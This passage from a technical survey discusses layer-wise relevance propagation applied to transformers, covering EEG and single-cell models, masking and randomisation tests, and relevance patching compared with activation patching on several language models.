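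Transformers also combine these operations in different ways, so writing rules for each new type of layer is laborious. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead applies LRP to the graph of elementary operations that a deep-learning library records for computing gradients. This makes LRP easier to run on a new architecture, but it doesn't by itself stop the results from depending on how multiplications are grouped, because the recorded graph follows the order in which the software performed them.

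### Brain recordings

Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, applied LRP to LaBraM, a transformer trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The model has 5.8 million parameters, with three convolutional blocks followed by 12 attention layers. They used AttnLRP's rules in the transformer layers, LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 in the convolutional blocks and the w² rule at the input.

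Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues first checked LRP on a task with a predictable answer. They trained LaBraM to detect heartbeats, which leave the strongest trace in the electrodes nearest the heart. LRP placed nearly all of the relevance on electrode Iz, the closest one in their set-up. But the signs of the scores flipped between training runs, so they interpreted the maps using the scores' absolute values.

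They then compared LRP with gradient × input on a model that predicts whether a person is moving, or imagining moving, the left or right fist. For each of 596 recordings, they replaced the signals of ten electrodes, in order of relevance, with the average over all electrodes at each moment. The score is an AOPC adapted to a model with one logit, whose sign gives the decision. They also averaged the maps over the test set and used the resulting order of electrodes for every recording.

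| Order of removal | AOPC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, one map per recording | 0.804 | 0.860 |
| Gradient × input, one map per recording | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| LRP, averaged map | 0.393 | 0.815 |
| Gradient × input, averaged map | 0.096 | 0.322 |
| Random | 0.052 | 0.271 |

The averaged gradient × input map did only marginally better than random, while the averaged LRP map did slightly better than individual gradient × input maps. A likely reason is that noisy scores with changing signs cancel out when averaged. Researchers who average gradient × input maps to find a general pattern may therefore lose most of the information in the individual maps.

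The comparison covers only one model, the best of five training runs, and the results varied widely between recordings. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the attention rules, because LRP used special rules in the convolutional blocks and for normalisation too. Given how much normalisation mattered in Ali and colleagues' tests, the attention rules may have contributed little to LRP's lead.

According to the maps, runs that failed on new people relied mostly on electrodes near the eyes, probably because the experiment showed its targets on the left or right of a screen. Successful runs relied on electrodes at the sides of the head, closer to areas linked with eye and face movement than with the hands. To check the role of the side electrodes, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues removed ten of them and retrained the model 20 times. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for left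 and right, was 0.530 without them and 0.736 in 20 runs with all electrodes. Like ROAR, this test shows that the electrodes carry useful information, but it shows only indirectly that the original model used it.

### Choosing LRP rules with a masking test

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* applies LRP to three models that predict a cell's type from the activity of its genes. Two are Cell2Sentence language models, which read a cell as a list of gene names sorted from most to least active. The third, scGPT, is a transformer built for gene data. The researchers froze each model, trained a linear classifier on its last layer, and used LRP to explain the classifier's logits.

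One study compared six attribution methods by masking genes in order of relevance. Each method's score is the area under the logit curve when the least relevant genes are masked first minus the area when the most relevant are masked first, so higher is better.

| Method | Cell2Sentence, Pythia-410M | Cell2Sentence, Gemma2-2B | scGPT, blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, constant attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
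| LRP, AttnLRP's attention rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and leaves out the rest of the network. On both language models, gradient × input did worse than a random order, so it tended to rank less relevant genes above more relevant ones.

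The researchers used the same test to choose a combination of LRP rules for each architecture. They applied the normalisation rule to all three models. For Gemma2, they also treated attention weights as constants and used the half-rule, which splits relevance equally between the factors of a gated product. Pythia and scGPT have no gated products, so they didn't need the half-rule, and the researchers used AttnLRP's attention rules for both. They chose each model's attention rule based on the masking scores.

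This selection barely affects the comparison with gradient × input, because either attention rule beats it by a wide margin on every model. It matters more for the comparison with integrated gradients on Pythia, where LRP leads by 0.123 with the better attention rule but by only 0.038 with the other. The results of integrated gradients also depend heavily on the reference input, as they did on CLEVR-XAI, so searching over settings only for LRP tilts the comparison in its favour.

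Whether tuning is fair therefore depends on whether LRP is the baseline or the method being advocated. Researchers proposing a new attribution method should tune LRP, because beating a badly configured baseline proves little. If they are arguing for LRP, they should tune the competing methods with the same search and report scores on inputs not used in that search. In either case, the result applies only to the chosen combination of rules on that architecture, and the score used to select the rules is not independent evidence for them, as with EVO-LRP's search.

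The single-cell study includes some checks beyond the selection test. Its second model predicts how cells respond when a gene is altered, and one input specifies the alteration. Removing that input lowered the correlation between predicted and actual responses from 0.506 to 0.035. In absolute values, LRP's scores for the input agreed well with the resulting changes in the output (Spearman correlation 0.814). Replacing AttnLRP's attention rules with constant weights in the upper part of this model hardly changed the ranking of genes (correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 for two versions of the map). The choice of attention rule matters much less here than in You and colleagues' tests on BERT.

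### Maps from untrained transformers

None of these results comes from a standard randomisation test. The closest is another experiment in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, which uses simulated cells with 128 genes and a known network of regulatory links between genes. The researchers measured how many of these links LRP ranked near the top for trained models, fully random models, and models that kept the pretrained scGPT but left the upper part untrained. This last kind is much like the first steps of a top-down randomisation.

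The number of links recovered rose during training. After five rounds, LRP already recovered more links than it did in the random models, while the model's own predictions did not. LRP's scores therefore depended on trained weights, including those in the upper part of the model.

This doesn't replace a randomisation test, because it measures how well the scores match the regulatory network, not how much each map changes. It also doesn't show that the scores identify direct causes. With only partial knowledge of the network, LRP did no better than on randomly rewired networks in which every gene kept the same number of links.

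The rank-one theorem doesn't apply to the transformer rules, because LRP-ε and both attention rules allow negative fractions, but these rules could still fail. Cascading randomisation and a comparison of maps for two different outputs would be more informative, especially for image transformers, where AttnLRP adds LRP-γ, which brings it closer to the positive-only rule.

### Patching internal components

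The same backward passes can score parts of a model instead of its inputs. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rank a transformer's attention heads, the separate attention calculations within a layer. It stopped the backward pass at the layer of interest.

A more direct way to test a component is activation patching. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and record how much the output changes. Since every component needs its own run, this is slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates the change from the gradient:

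estimated change = (a′ − a) · ∂S/∂a

where a and a′ are the component's activations in the two runs. One backward pass gives estimates for all components. Gradient × input is the special case where the sign is reversed and a′ is zero.

*RelP* (2025) proposes relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with LRP's coefficient, the component's relevance divided by its activation. The two are identical with LRP-0 in a ReLU network but differ at operations such as layer normalisation. In the earlier example with inputs (5, 2, −1), patching x₁ from 5 to −1 changes the first output by −1.93. The gradient estimate is −0.41, while the estimate from the coefficient with a constant standard deviation is −1.63. For a small patch from 5 to 4, the real change is −0.09, and the gradient estimate of −0.07 is closer than the coefficient's −0.27. Relevance patching should therefore have its greatest advantage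 when the two prompts produce very different activations.

*RelP* compared both estimates with true activation patching on eight language models, including three sizes of GPT-2, Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-2B. The task was to identify the indirect object of a sentence, such as continuing "Mary and John went to the shop and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100 prompts, relevance patching correlated more closely with activation patching, particularly for the outputs of the feed-forward blocks (the layers between attention layers) and for the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output).

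This is stronger evidence than a comparison of heatmaps, because activation patching measures an effect in the model itself. But it covers only one task and one kind of intervention, and a Pearson correlation doesn't show whether the estimated changes are the right size. The newest language models tested, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, date from 2024.
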